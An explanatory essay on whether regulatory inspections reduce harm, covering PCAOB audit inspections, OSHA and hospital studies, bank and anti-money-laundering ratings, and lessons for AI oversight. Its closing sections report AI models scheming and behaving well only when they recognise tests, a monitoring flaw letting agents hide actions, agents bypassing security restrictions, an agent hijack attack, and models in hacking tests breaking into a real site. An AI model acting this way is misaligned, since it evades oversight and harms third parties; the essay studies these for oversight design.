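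Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, spent two years at the PCAOB with access to its confidential records for 2003 to 2013, including the names of clients. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes the results. After a critical finding, the audit firm spent 9 percent more hours on that client the next year than on clients whose audits weren't inspected. Partners, the most senior auditors, spent 20 percent more. Two years later, those clients restated their financial statements less often. The partners' extra hours suggest that the findings concerned more than paperwork, since firms would probably have left paperwork corrections to junior staff.

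Clean inspections had the opposite effect. Audit quality fell the next year, and audit hours fell the year after that. Aobdia suggests that teams either relaxed because the PCAOB was less likely to pick the same audit again soon, or concluded that they had been doing more than necessary. Auditors who specialised in an industry didn't cut back, perhaps because their clients expect better work.

Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good years to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that tendency can't easily explain why firms also put more hours into uninspected audits when another audit in the same office, or under the same partner, received a finding.

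Whether inspections do good overall also depends largely on how they affect uninspected audits. At the largest firms the PCAOB inspected about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year, and 72 percent of inspected audits passed. At that rate 36 would pass and 14 would fail. Suppose all audits are the same size and a pass reduces the next year's hours by 5 percent, an invented figure. The 36 passes would then lose 1.8 audits' worth of work and the 14 failures would gain about 1.3, so total effort on inspected audits would fall. But if the other 950 audits each gained 0.1 percent, that would add nearly one audit's worth of work and make the overall effect positive. Aobdia thinks the real net effect is also positive, and suggests more random inspections so that a team that has just passed can't relax.

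A study of banks is less encouraging. A bank has to estimate how much of the money it has lent will not be repaid, and its auditor has to judge whether the estimate is reasonable. After inspectors criticised auditors' work, these loan-loss estimates became more conservative and less accurate.

For example, suppose a bank expects to lose $20 million, and an inspector objects that the auditor didn't test the bank's assumptions properly. The next year the auditor could test them properly, which is expensive, or it could press the bank to set aside $30 million, which nobody is likely to call reckless. If the bank then loses $20 million, the accounts overstated its losses by $10 million, and investors thought it less profitable than it was. The bank may also have turned away borrowers it could have afforded to lend to. DeFond and Lennox ruled out this kind of caution fairly convincingly for control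 opinions. The difference may be that an auditor needs specific evidence to report a control weakness but can press for a higher estimate without any.

Audit firms also inspect their own work. Aobdia and Reining Petacchi found that audit teams could predict which audits their firm would pick for these internal inspections. The inspections changed how hard the teams worked, but the quality of the clients' financial reports stayed the same. A team that expects an inspection can spend its extra hours on whatever the inspectors will check, a problem that was predictable from the earlier arithmetic on audit files. The result also weakens the case for treating hours as a sign of quality. In the study of PCAOB findings, longer hours were followed by fewer restatements, but here they apparently had no measurable benefit.

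PCAOB inspections and firms' internal inspections differ in the consequences of a bad result. The PCAOB publishes its findings, though without naming the client, and DeFond and Lennox cite interviews in which auditors said that bad inspections hurt their pay and promotion. Firms can presumably attach penalties to internal inspections too, but they have less reason than the PCAOB to look for problems that would embarrass them.

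### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspections of the six largest American firms. Ho and Flook give the results, with those of the previous two years:

| Deficiency rate | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
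| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A September analysis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, put the odds of the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. The author had the AI model Claude do the calculation and then checked it. The firms' results correspond to 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025, a gap of 11.8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.0. A standard test gives odds of roughly 1 in 10,000, close to the published figure.

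That rules out chance in the sampling of audits, but not a change in how inspectors chose or judged them, because the calculation assumes that both years' samples were random and judged by the same standard.

The analysis's second argument is that the improvement was implausibly large given the existing trend. If the fall from 2023 to 2024 had repeated, the rate would have been 14 percent rather than 8. This argument is much weaker than the first, because the rates for 2023 and 2024 also come from samples, and projecting them forward magnifies their errors. The gap of about 6 points has a standard error of about 6 points. Projecting the trend from 2022 instead gives 17 percent, which makes the gap a little over two standard errors. So the fall was real, but it may not have been much faster than before.

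The 8 percent rate is also less strange than it looks beside the figures in the table. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives the Big Four's rate as 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021. If deficiency rates closely tracked audit quality, the Big Four's audits would have become twice as bad between 2020 and 2022 and then three times as good by 2025. Some of the change in rates probably came from the inspectors rather than the audits.

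### Three explanations

The firms say that their audits improved, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that PCAOB staff suggested causes for the smaller fall in 2024, such as more face-to-face work and better training. That fall came under Erica Williams, who chaired the board from January 2022 to July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* calculates that her penalties against auditors made up 76 percent of all those the PCAOB had ever imposed. It is therefore hard to attribute at least the start of the improvement to a lenient regulator.

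Inspectors could also have chosen easier audits in 2025, or easier parts of the same audits, which would lower the rate even if the firms changed nothing. The Blue Sky analysis raises the question of whether the selection changed, but there is no public answer.

The analysis leans towards a change in the regulator's posture. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one member of the board. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million to $362.1 million. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor.

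Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* objects that the new members arrived in 2026, after the 2025 inspections were over. They therefore could not have influenced the inspectors' visits. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) records that the acting chair had already reported fewer deficiencies in September 2025, before any of them took office. But the new board approved the final reports, and the Blue Sky analysis raises the suspicion that the board or the SEC removed findings at that stage.

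The evidence for this is the dates of the reports. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which could mean that PwC and EY had challenged their findings. The author admits that this is speculation. The dates also fit the results poorly, because Deloitte's rate fell by almost two-thirds even though its report was one of the two earliest.

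The amount of interference required also makes it less likely to be the full explanation. At a rate of 14 percent, the PCAOB would have reported about 36 deficient audits at the Big Four, but it reported 20. The board or the SEC would have had to clear about 16 audits completely to produce the difference, or about 24 if the rate would otherwise have been 17 percent. Confidential pressure on that scale is possible, but it would be much more than a dispute over a few borderline cases.

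Other groups of auditors provide a little evidence on whether inspectors became more lenient. Jha reports the PCAOB's October figures, which show that the deficiency rate at small American firms outside the big networks fell from 53 to 32 percent. Those firms have little political influence, so favours to the Big Four can't explain their improvement. Among foreign firms in the big networks, though, the rate rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent. If inspectors had become more lenient with everyone, it should have fallen there too.

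Regulators outside the United States saw no sudden improvement in 2025. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 34 percent of files in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. An international survey found problems in slightly more audits than the year before, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. These regulators inspect members of the same global networks, so the change in 2025 seems to have been mostly limited to the United States. American firms may have improved in ways that their foreign partners didn't, or American regulators may have become more lenient towards them.

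Better auditing probably explains a good part of the fall, since the fall began early and occurred at firms of every size. Even the PCAOB is unsure how much of the last drop reflects real improvement. In October, Logothetis said that the PCAOB's first task was to identify what had produced the results.

The PCAOB could learn a lot by counting how many draft findings were dropped before publication, and at which stage. It could also remove the dates and firms' names from 2024 and 2025 files, mix them, and ask experienced inspectors to judge them again. With the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level, about 130 files from each year would be enough to detect a fall from 20 to 8 percent. If the new judgments showed the same fall, a change in inspectors' standards couldn't be the cause, though the choice of audits still could. Restatements will eventually provide another check,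 but errors in the 2024 accounts, which many of the 2025 inspections covered, may take years to be discovered.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB has survived. Its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) page shows that on 19 November it approved a 2026–2030 strategic plan and a 2027 budget, and proposed a permanent programme to inspect the auditors of broker-dealers (firms that trade securities). Earlier that month it created five specialised enforcement units.

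However, the PCAOB's inspections are about to change in ways that will make the deficiency rate harder to interpret. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member says that inspections will focus more on firms' quality control systems. Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits.

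Letting a firm help choose which audits are inspected may also help inspectors find the riskiest ones, since a firm knows its clients better than any outsider. But the firm can then better predict inspections, and predictability seemed to be the weakness of the internal programmes. If the deficiency rate falls again in 2027, the new method will be one more possible reason.

### How much of this applies to AI

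The findings about how auditors behave are the most useful for AI, because AI auditors have the same incentives. With limited hours and a reputation to protect, they will probably work harder where inspectors have found fault and may relax after a clean result. An AI oversight body should therefore keep some inspections random, including a few at firms that have just passed. The loan-loss result suggests that it should also check for false alarms. After criticism, an AI auditor could protect itself by calling every model dangerous, just as a bank's auditor can insist on a larger estimate of loan losses.

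Auditors probably responded to the PCAOB in part because it publishes its findings and can punish firms. An AI oversight body that only offered private advice would have much less reason to expect the same response.

These measures would work poorly for AI auditors. Inspectors can call a financial auditor's evidence insufficient because detailed standards describe what the auditor has to do. But according to interviews cited by DeFond and Lennox, financial auditors often regard a finding as a difference in professional judgment. AI auditors would have a better case for that objection, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough to call a safeguard adequate. A deficiency rate could still work for narrow questions, such as whether the auditor tested the model version that the developer released.

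AI also has no equivalent of financial restatements. Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help with cyberattacks, an auditor agrees, and a better test six months later shows that it could all along. The developer might mention the new result in its next model's documentation and never correct the old report. A rule could require the developer to publish a correction that identifies the original claim and the auditor who accepted it. Researchers could then work out how often auditors had raised the problem in cases that later proved serious, as Rice and Weber did for control weaknesses. This would depend on people continuing to test old models, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

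The shortage of audits is harder to fix. If an AI oversight body inspected ten audits a year and the deficiency rate fell from 20 to 8 percent, it would find about one deficient audit a year instead of two. At that pace, inspecting 130 audits before a reform and 130 after it would take 26 years.

An oversight body could learn more from each audit by comparing its parts. In an audit of 30 safeguards, for example, it could tell the auditor which 15 it will inspect, chosen at random, and later have someone independently recheck all 30. Ten such audits would give 150 safeguards in each group. If the auditor missed fewer faults in the safeguards it knew would be inspected, expecting inspection would have improved its work on them, though perhaps at the expense of the rest. To check whether the rest suffered, the oversight body could announce no inspections for a few audits and compare their fault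 detection rates with those for the uninspected safeguards in the other audits.

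## Evidence on whether public regulators reduce harm

Studies of financial auditors use proxies such as restatements because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. Some public regulators are easier to evaluate because the harm they try to prevent is common and recorded. Injured workers file compensation claims, and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, records its patients' deaths. Researchers have used such records to check whether inspections reduce harm. They can be most confident in their findings where a regulator chose at random some of the sites it inspected.

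### Injuries at work

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. They looked at changes over time in both groups:

effect = (change at inspected firms) − (change at comparison firms)

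The study compared the change in injuries at inspected firms with the change at other firms. If injuries fell from 10 to 8 a year at inspected firms and from 10 to 9 at the others, the estimated effect of inspection would be one injury prevented a year. In the study, inspections cut injuries by an estimated 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for their cost. (These percentages are converted from the published limits, which appear to be in logarithms.) If both estimates are right, the average injury also became 18 percent cheaper, because 0.74 / 0.906 = 0.82. Inspections may therefore have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

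The choice of data mattered as much as the lottery. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that most earlier researchers had relied on employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, which raises the number of recorded injuries. After the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Levine and his colleagues instead used workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change anyone's reasons for recording them.

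Levine and his coauthors also looked for damage to the firms and found none. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall in injuries lasted at least five years. Compensation costs at these firms averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26 percent saving over five years comes to about $33,000 per inspection. Levine's estimate of the total saving, $98,000 to $197,000, is much less reliable because it depends on what business executives told an insurer about the indirect costs of injuries.

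The US Department of Labor rated the evidence from the study only "moderate", although Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked but not which others had been in the draw, so they had to choose comparison firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, and a firm they skipped could have ended up in the comparison group. The department still attributes at least part of the fall in injuries to the inspections, because the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

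The same researchers later used a complete lottery from an OSHA programme that aimed inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and drew lots to decide which to visit each year. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the study, which the foundation supported, of 13,251 establishments between 2001 and 2010. At establishments picked by the lottery, injuries that kept someone off work fell by 3 percent over the year of the inspection and the next three. If the lottery had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

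The 3 percent understates what an inspection does, because OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the establishments the lottery picked. It also inspected 24 percent of the rest within three years. The usual correction divides the effect by the difference between those shares:

3% / (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5.4%

This is rough, since the two groups tended to be inspected at different times. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect of 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a 2024 article by Johnson and colleagues for general readers, mentions only the 9 percent. But the 3 percent comes from an analysis the researchers committed to in advance, which left less room for choosing a method that gives a larger answer. The evidence that inspections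 reduce injuries is fairly good, but the size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of about two.

OSHA could also have chosen its sites better. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, and OSHA tends to favour those with bad past records. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with the same budget. Inspecting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well. A regulator can therefore carry out effective inspections and still prevent much less harm than it could, which an estimate of the average inspection's effect would not reveal.

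None of these figures includes deterrence. Levine acknowledged that his method can't measure how the threat of an inspection affects other workplaces. If the comparison firms also became safer because they feared an inspection, the study understates Cal/OSHA's effect.

### Twice the inspections, slightly less pollution

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a regulator can prevent more harm by inspecting more often. The trial, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, was separate from the one on that state's private pollution auditors. It doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random within that group. Compliance with pollution standards rose only slightly.

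Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses where to go, it may visit the plants it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants get fewer than one visit a year. The extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose.

Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and an inspection cuts pollution by 10 tonnes at an extreme polluter and by 1 tonne at any other plant. Twenty random inspections will reach two extreme polluters on average and cut pollution by 2 × 10 + 18 × 1 = 38 tonnes. If the regulator instead inspects 20 plants it suspects of being extreme polluters, and half of them are, it cuts pollution by 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 110 tonnes, nearly three times as much.

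The researchers' own estimate is also a factor of three. It comes from simulating a model of how the regulator chooses plants, fitted to data from the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The researchers also conclude that the regulator knows rather little about which plants pollute, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Inspections at these plants doubled, but the trial shows that a large increase in inspections can do little to reduce pollution. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of how well Gujarat's regulator performed. The trial also complicates the case for random inspections. They are hard to predict and let researchers measure an effect, but they can lead to much less abatement if they replace well-targeted ones. The federal workplace lottery partly avoided this problem by drawing only from workplaces that already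 had high injury rates. Judging a regulator solely by its random inspections may also underrate it, because this ignores its skill in choosing targets.

### Inspecting hospitals

American hospitals need either accreditation from an independent organisation or an inspection by their state before Medicare will pay them. In the BMJ, Lam and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by their state, using records of 4.2 million Medicare patients. Because both groups are inspected, the study compares two kinds of inspector and can't show what would happen without inspection.

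| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.8) |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.3) |

The top row of the table shows four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients at accredited hospitals. That difference would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it, and it missed only the strict threshold the researchers had set beforehand. The result is therefore less clear-cut than it was made out to be by Crist, who wrote for Reuters Health that the team found no difference in death rates. Patients, however, rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did no better than those with other accreditors.

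Pellegrini (2019) argues in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that accreditation can't improve every aspect of quality, so researchers should judge it by the outcomes it is designed to improve. The two groups of hospitals may also differ in ways unrelated to who inspects them. For example, a group with more small hospitals might have a lower death rate because small hospitals send their sickest patients elsewhere, or a higher one because they lack specialists. The researchers adjusted for differences in risk between patients, but the comparison was still observational.

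A better method is to compare each hospital with itself at different times. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months, so patients who arrive during an inspection should be much like those who arrive two weeks earlier. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. Adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the difference to 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22.

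That is about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted during inspections. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The real fall was larger than 99.5 percent of those from the shuffled dates. At major teaching hospitals the adjusted fall was 0.38 points, though the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.74.

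Deaths fell, but most of what inspectors check didn't improve. For example, infections caught in hospital stayed at the same level, even though inspectors watch whether staff wash their hands. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were more vigilant because someone was watching. The effect also faded soon after the inspectors left, whereas the fall in workplace injuries lasted for years. This may be because a guard installed on a machine is still there after the inspector leaves, but nurses have to keep up their extra attention every day. The result also suggests a problem with Pellegrini's advice, because someone who measured only the outcomes that inspectors target would have concluded that the visits achieved nothing.

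Experiments with hospital inspection are rare. In *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Flodgren, Gonçalves‐Bradley and Pomey (2016) searched for rigorous evaluations and found only two studies that met their criteria. One tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, during an English inspection programme. The reviewers re-analysed its data and found no statistically significant effect.

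The other study randomly assigned 20 public hospitals in South Africa to an accreditation programme or a comparison group. According to Cochrane, average compliance with the programme's standards rose from 48 to 78 percent in the accreditation group and stayed at 43 percent in the comparison group. Eight indicators of the quality of care improved by a median of only 2.4 percent, with a range of −1.9 to +11.8 percent. Only one of them, nurses' perception of quality and teamwork, improved significantly. This is among the most direct evidence available that procedures can improve without clearly better results, though 20 hospitals are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

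Weaker studies tend to be more favourable. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes an earlier collection of 56 articles, most of which used questionnaires. The staff, patients and others surveyed generally thought accreditation had done good. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a later review, covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a positive effect and 5 did not. But the favourable mortality studies came from only two accreditation schemes, in the United States and Denmark, and well-run hospitals may simply find the standards easier to meet.

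*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found that accreditation brought no significant overall improvement and that deaths in hospital may have risen. Accredited hospitals might have started to attract sicker patients, but the researchers doubted that this was a sufficient explanation, because deaths from heart attacks rose too.

### Scoring bank supervisors

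The studies so far measure how inspections affect those inspected. Another approach is to score the regulator and check whether a higher score goes with less harm. For years, assessors have rated countries' bank supervision on how well it complies with the Basel Core Principles, an international standard.

Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, tested whether these ratings are linked to safer banks, using data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured safety with the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its profits vary:

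Z = (average return on assets + capital / assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between a country's compliance and its banks' Z-scores, either for the overall compliance rating or for any individual part of it. A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its return would have to fall below average to wipe out its capital. For example, a bank with an average return of 1 percent, capital worth 9 percent of its assets and a standard deviation of 2 percent has a Z-score of (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. They also found no robust link when they calculated a Z-score for each country's whole banking system.

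*Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), an earlier study, was slightly more encouraging. It found that the rating agency Moody's gave higher financial strength ratings to banks in countries that complied with the principles on providing information. Compliance with the other principles was not robustly associated with ratings. However, Moody's ratings are opinions, and analysts may trust a bank more when they can see more of its accounts.

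These results don't prove that bank supervision is useless. Every country in the sample supervises its banks, and a government may work hardest on compliance after its banks get into trouble, which would hide a benefit. The Z-score can also miss risk, because a bank that makes the same risky bet every year can report steady profits and score well until the bet fails. Still, anyone who uses compliance ratings as evidence of safety has to show that the ratings predict safety. Two of the researchers who had found a partial link couldn't confirm it with Z-scores across 86 countries.

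### When "effectiveness" counts activity

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, tried to fix this weakness by rating results directly. It gives each country two sets of marks. Technical compliance measures whether the country has adopted the laws and powers in FATF's 40 recommendations. Effectiveness measures whether the system works in practice, with separate marks from low to high on 11 "immediate outcomes". A country that requires companies to register their owners could still get a low mark for effectiveness if nobody checks the register.

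Since 2014, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has rated how well countries' anti-money-laundering measures work, as well as whether their laws meet its standards. Transparency International's *Stopping Dirty Money* put the average effectiveness score at 32 percent across the 70 countries assessed by the time it was published. A comparison of laws alone would have missed how badly many countries apply them.

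*Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (Pol, 2018) argues that most of what FATF calls outcomes are really outputs and activities. One of the 11 outcomes, for example, is that authorities investigate money laundering and prosecute and punish offenders. But prosecutions may rise just because there are more launderers to catch. The rules are meant to reduce serious crime such as drug trafficking and terrorism, and the ratings don't measure whether such crime has fallen. Pol warns that countries may divert effort from reducing crime to improving their ratings. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argue that the evaluations lack the data needed to judge effectiveness.

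In a later paper, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol estimates that the whole system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. The first estimate is rough because nobody has good figures for criminal income. The amount recovered also leaves out crimes that people didn't commit because they couldn't have hidden the proceeds. But even if the true share were fifty times as high, it would be below 5 percent, so "32 percent effective" does not mean that the authorities stop a third of dirty money.

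The same paper traces the difficulty to the start of the modern system in 1990, when governments set no measurable target for reducing crime. Without a target or a baseline from that time, evaluators today can't calculate how much crime the rules have prevented. AI regulators are at that stage now. Before new rules take effect, they could record with little effort how often safeguards fail, but they couldn't collect that baseline afterwards.

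### Applying the same methods to AI

The best evaluations studied frequent harms at many sites, and had a comparison group and data that the regulator didn't control. Money laundering is frequent, but nobody can count it reliably. Bank collapses are rare even though there are many banks, so researchers had to measure risk instead.

Serious AI incidents are too rare to use for comparing overseers, as the earlier calculations showed. In the Gujarat trial, researchers judged inspections by how much pollution the plants released rather than by illness among people nearby. A comparable measure for AI would be how often a developer's agents break their access rules, or how many published methods of bypassing a filter still work a month later. If agents broke a rule in 1 percent of work sessions and inspection reduced that to 0.9 percent, detecting the difference would take about 148,000 sessions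 in each group, according to the formula used earlier for detection rates. A large developer's agents could plausibly complete that many in days. The real number would be higher, since one bad instruction can affect thousands of sessions at once. Fewer broken rules also may not mean fewer catastrophes.

The shortage of sites is harder to overcome. The federal workplace study had 13,251 establishments, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. Counting each company's safeguards separately helps less than it seems to, because safeguards in the same company share managers, engineers and budgets. Let N be the total number of safeguards, m the number in each company, and ρ the share of the variation between safeguards that is due to the company they belong to. If a regulator inspects all the safeguards at some companies and none at the others, the number of independent observations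 is effectively

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 safeguards at each of five companies and a within-company correlation of ρ = 0.2, the 150 safeguards provide only as much information as about 22 independent ones. Randomly choosing which safeguards to inspect within each company avoids most of this loss. However, engineers who repair an inspected safeguard may repair the others too, which would make the inspection appear less effective than it was.

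Thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use AI without developing it. A regulator that can inspect only a few of them each year could choose which ones by lottery, as OSHA did. The results would provide good evidence on whether inspection prevents everyday harms such as wrongly rejected job applications, but little evidence on whether it prevents the theft of a dangerous model.

A comparison group of uninspected developers may also be unacceptable. OSHA has to leave most workplaces uninspected anyway, so choosing which to inspect by lottery doesn't leave more of them uninspected. A regulator with five dangerous developers can inspect them all, and the public would expect it to. It could still make unannounced visits in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers could compare those weeks with the ones on either side, as Barnett and colleagues did. This would reveal only short-lived changes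 in conduct. To measure lasting changes, the regulator could randomise the order in which developers enter a new inspection programme, though with five developers that comparison would be very weak.

Volunteers make a particularly bad comparison group. OSHA runs a voluntary safety programme whose members have injury rates far below average, but Levine points out that firms need a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved since adopting the methods. A government would make the same mistake if it admitted only AI developers with clean records to a voluntary scheme, then cited those records as proof that the scheme works.

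Independent data may be the easiest of the four to arrange, although AI has little of it today. The California researchers used insurance claims, and the hospital researchers used Medicare's records. Most evidence about AI agents is in the developers' own logs, and a regulator that publishes the incident statistics is partly reporting on its own performance. But independent researchers found the agents' messages on the German wiki, and companies that an agent attacks have their own records. Insurers might eventually have claims to analyse.

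A legislature could also require developers to keep their agents' logs and give random samples to a body outside the regulator, such as a state audit office. Reviewers there could grade the samples without knowing which weeks had included an inspection, so that their opinion of the regulator wouldn't affect the grades. A developer might still leave the worst behaviour out of its logs. The audit office could test for this by staging a few harmless rule violations and checking whether they appear in the samples.

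## The record of AI evaluators and government AI institutes

Outside evaluators of advanced AI have too short a record for the methods that researchers used on workplaces and hospitals. Judging them therefore requires checking, in individual cases, what the evaluator found, whether the developer fixed it, and who confirmed the fix.

### Faults that developers fixed

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that CAISI found. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on other websites.

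CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. A less persistent evaluator could have found the same flaws and reported that they didn't matter.

CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so customers were already using it with these flaws. The account of this success also comes from OpenAI, which credits the work with "real-world security improvements". CAISI could easily confirm a repair by repeating its attack. If the repair had done nothing and each attempt still had a 50% chance of success, ten new attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). But even if all ten failed, a slightly different attack might still work.

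Fixes to a model's behaviour are harder to confirm. In a September 2025 study summarised in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo and OpenAI tested a training method meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developer doesn't share. The training greatly reduced scheming but didn't eliminate it. The models had also become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well only when they recognised a test.

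In summer 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches when they published their summary in October.

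The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August and covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before the first day. OpenAI was expanding the system during the pilot, so a second visit could check whether the patches work and whether the expansion introduced new faults.

METR has also worked inside Anthropic. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, a tester spent three weeks there for a METR study published in May 2026, looking for ways a malicious model could operate without getting caught. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved across the major companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

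Changes that follow METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk are easier to confirm. If METR objects to a claim and Anthropic withdraws it, readers can compare the two versions.

### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluator can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) describes two evaluations, disclosed in August, in which models went beyond the test and interacted with real systems.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran one of them. It asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated target and told them they had no internet access. But Irregular had misconfigured the test, so the models did have access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and operated the site with login details it had found. When OpenAI published its account,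 Irregular's audit was still under way but had found no effect beyond the site's own data. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected parties received a warning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other evaluation. It had allowed internet access and switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking to learn what a real attacker could do with the models. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services, and the others involved another company's models. AISI said one possible cause was that it had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

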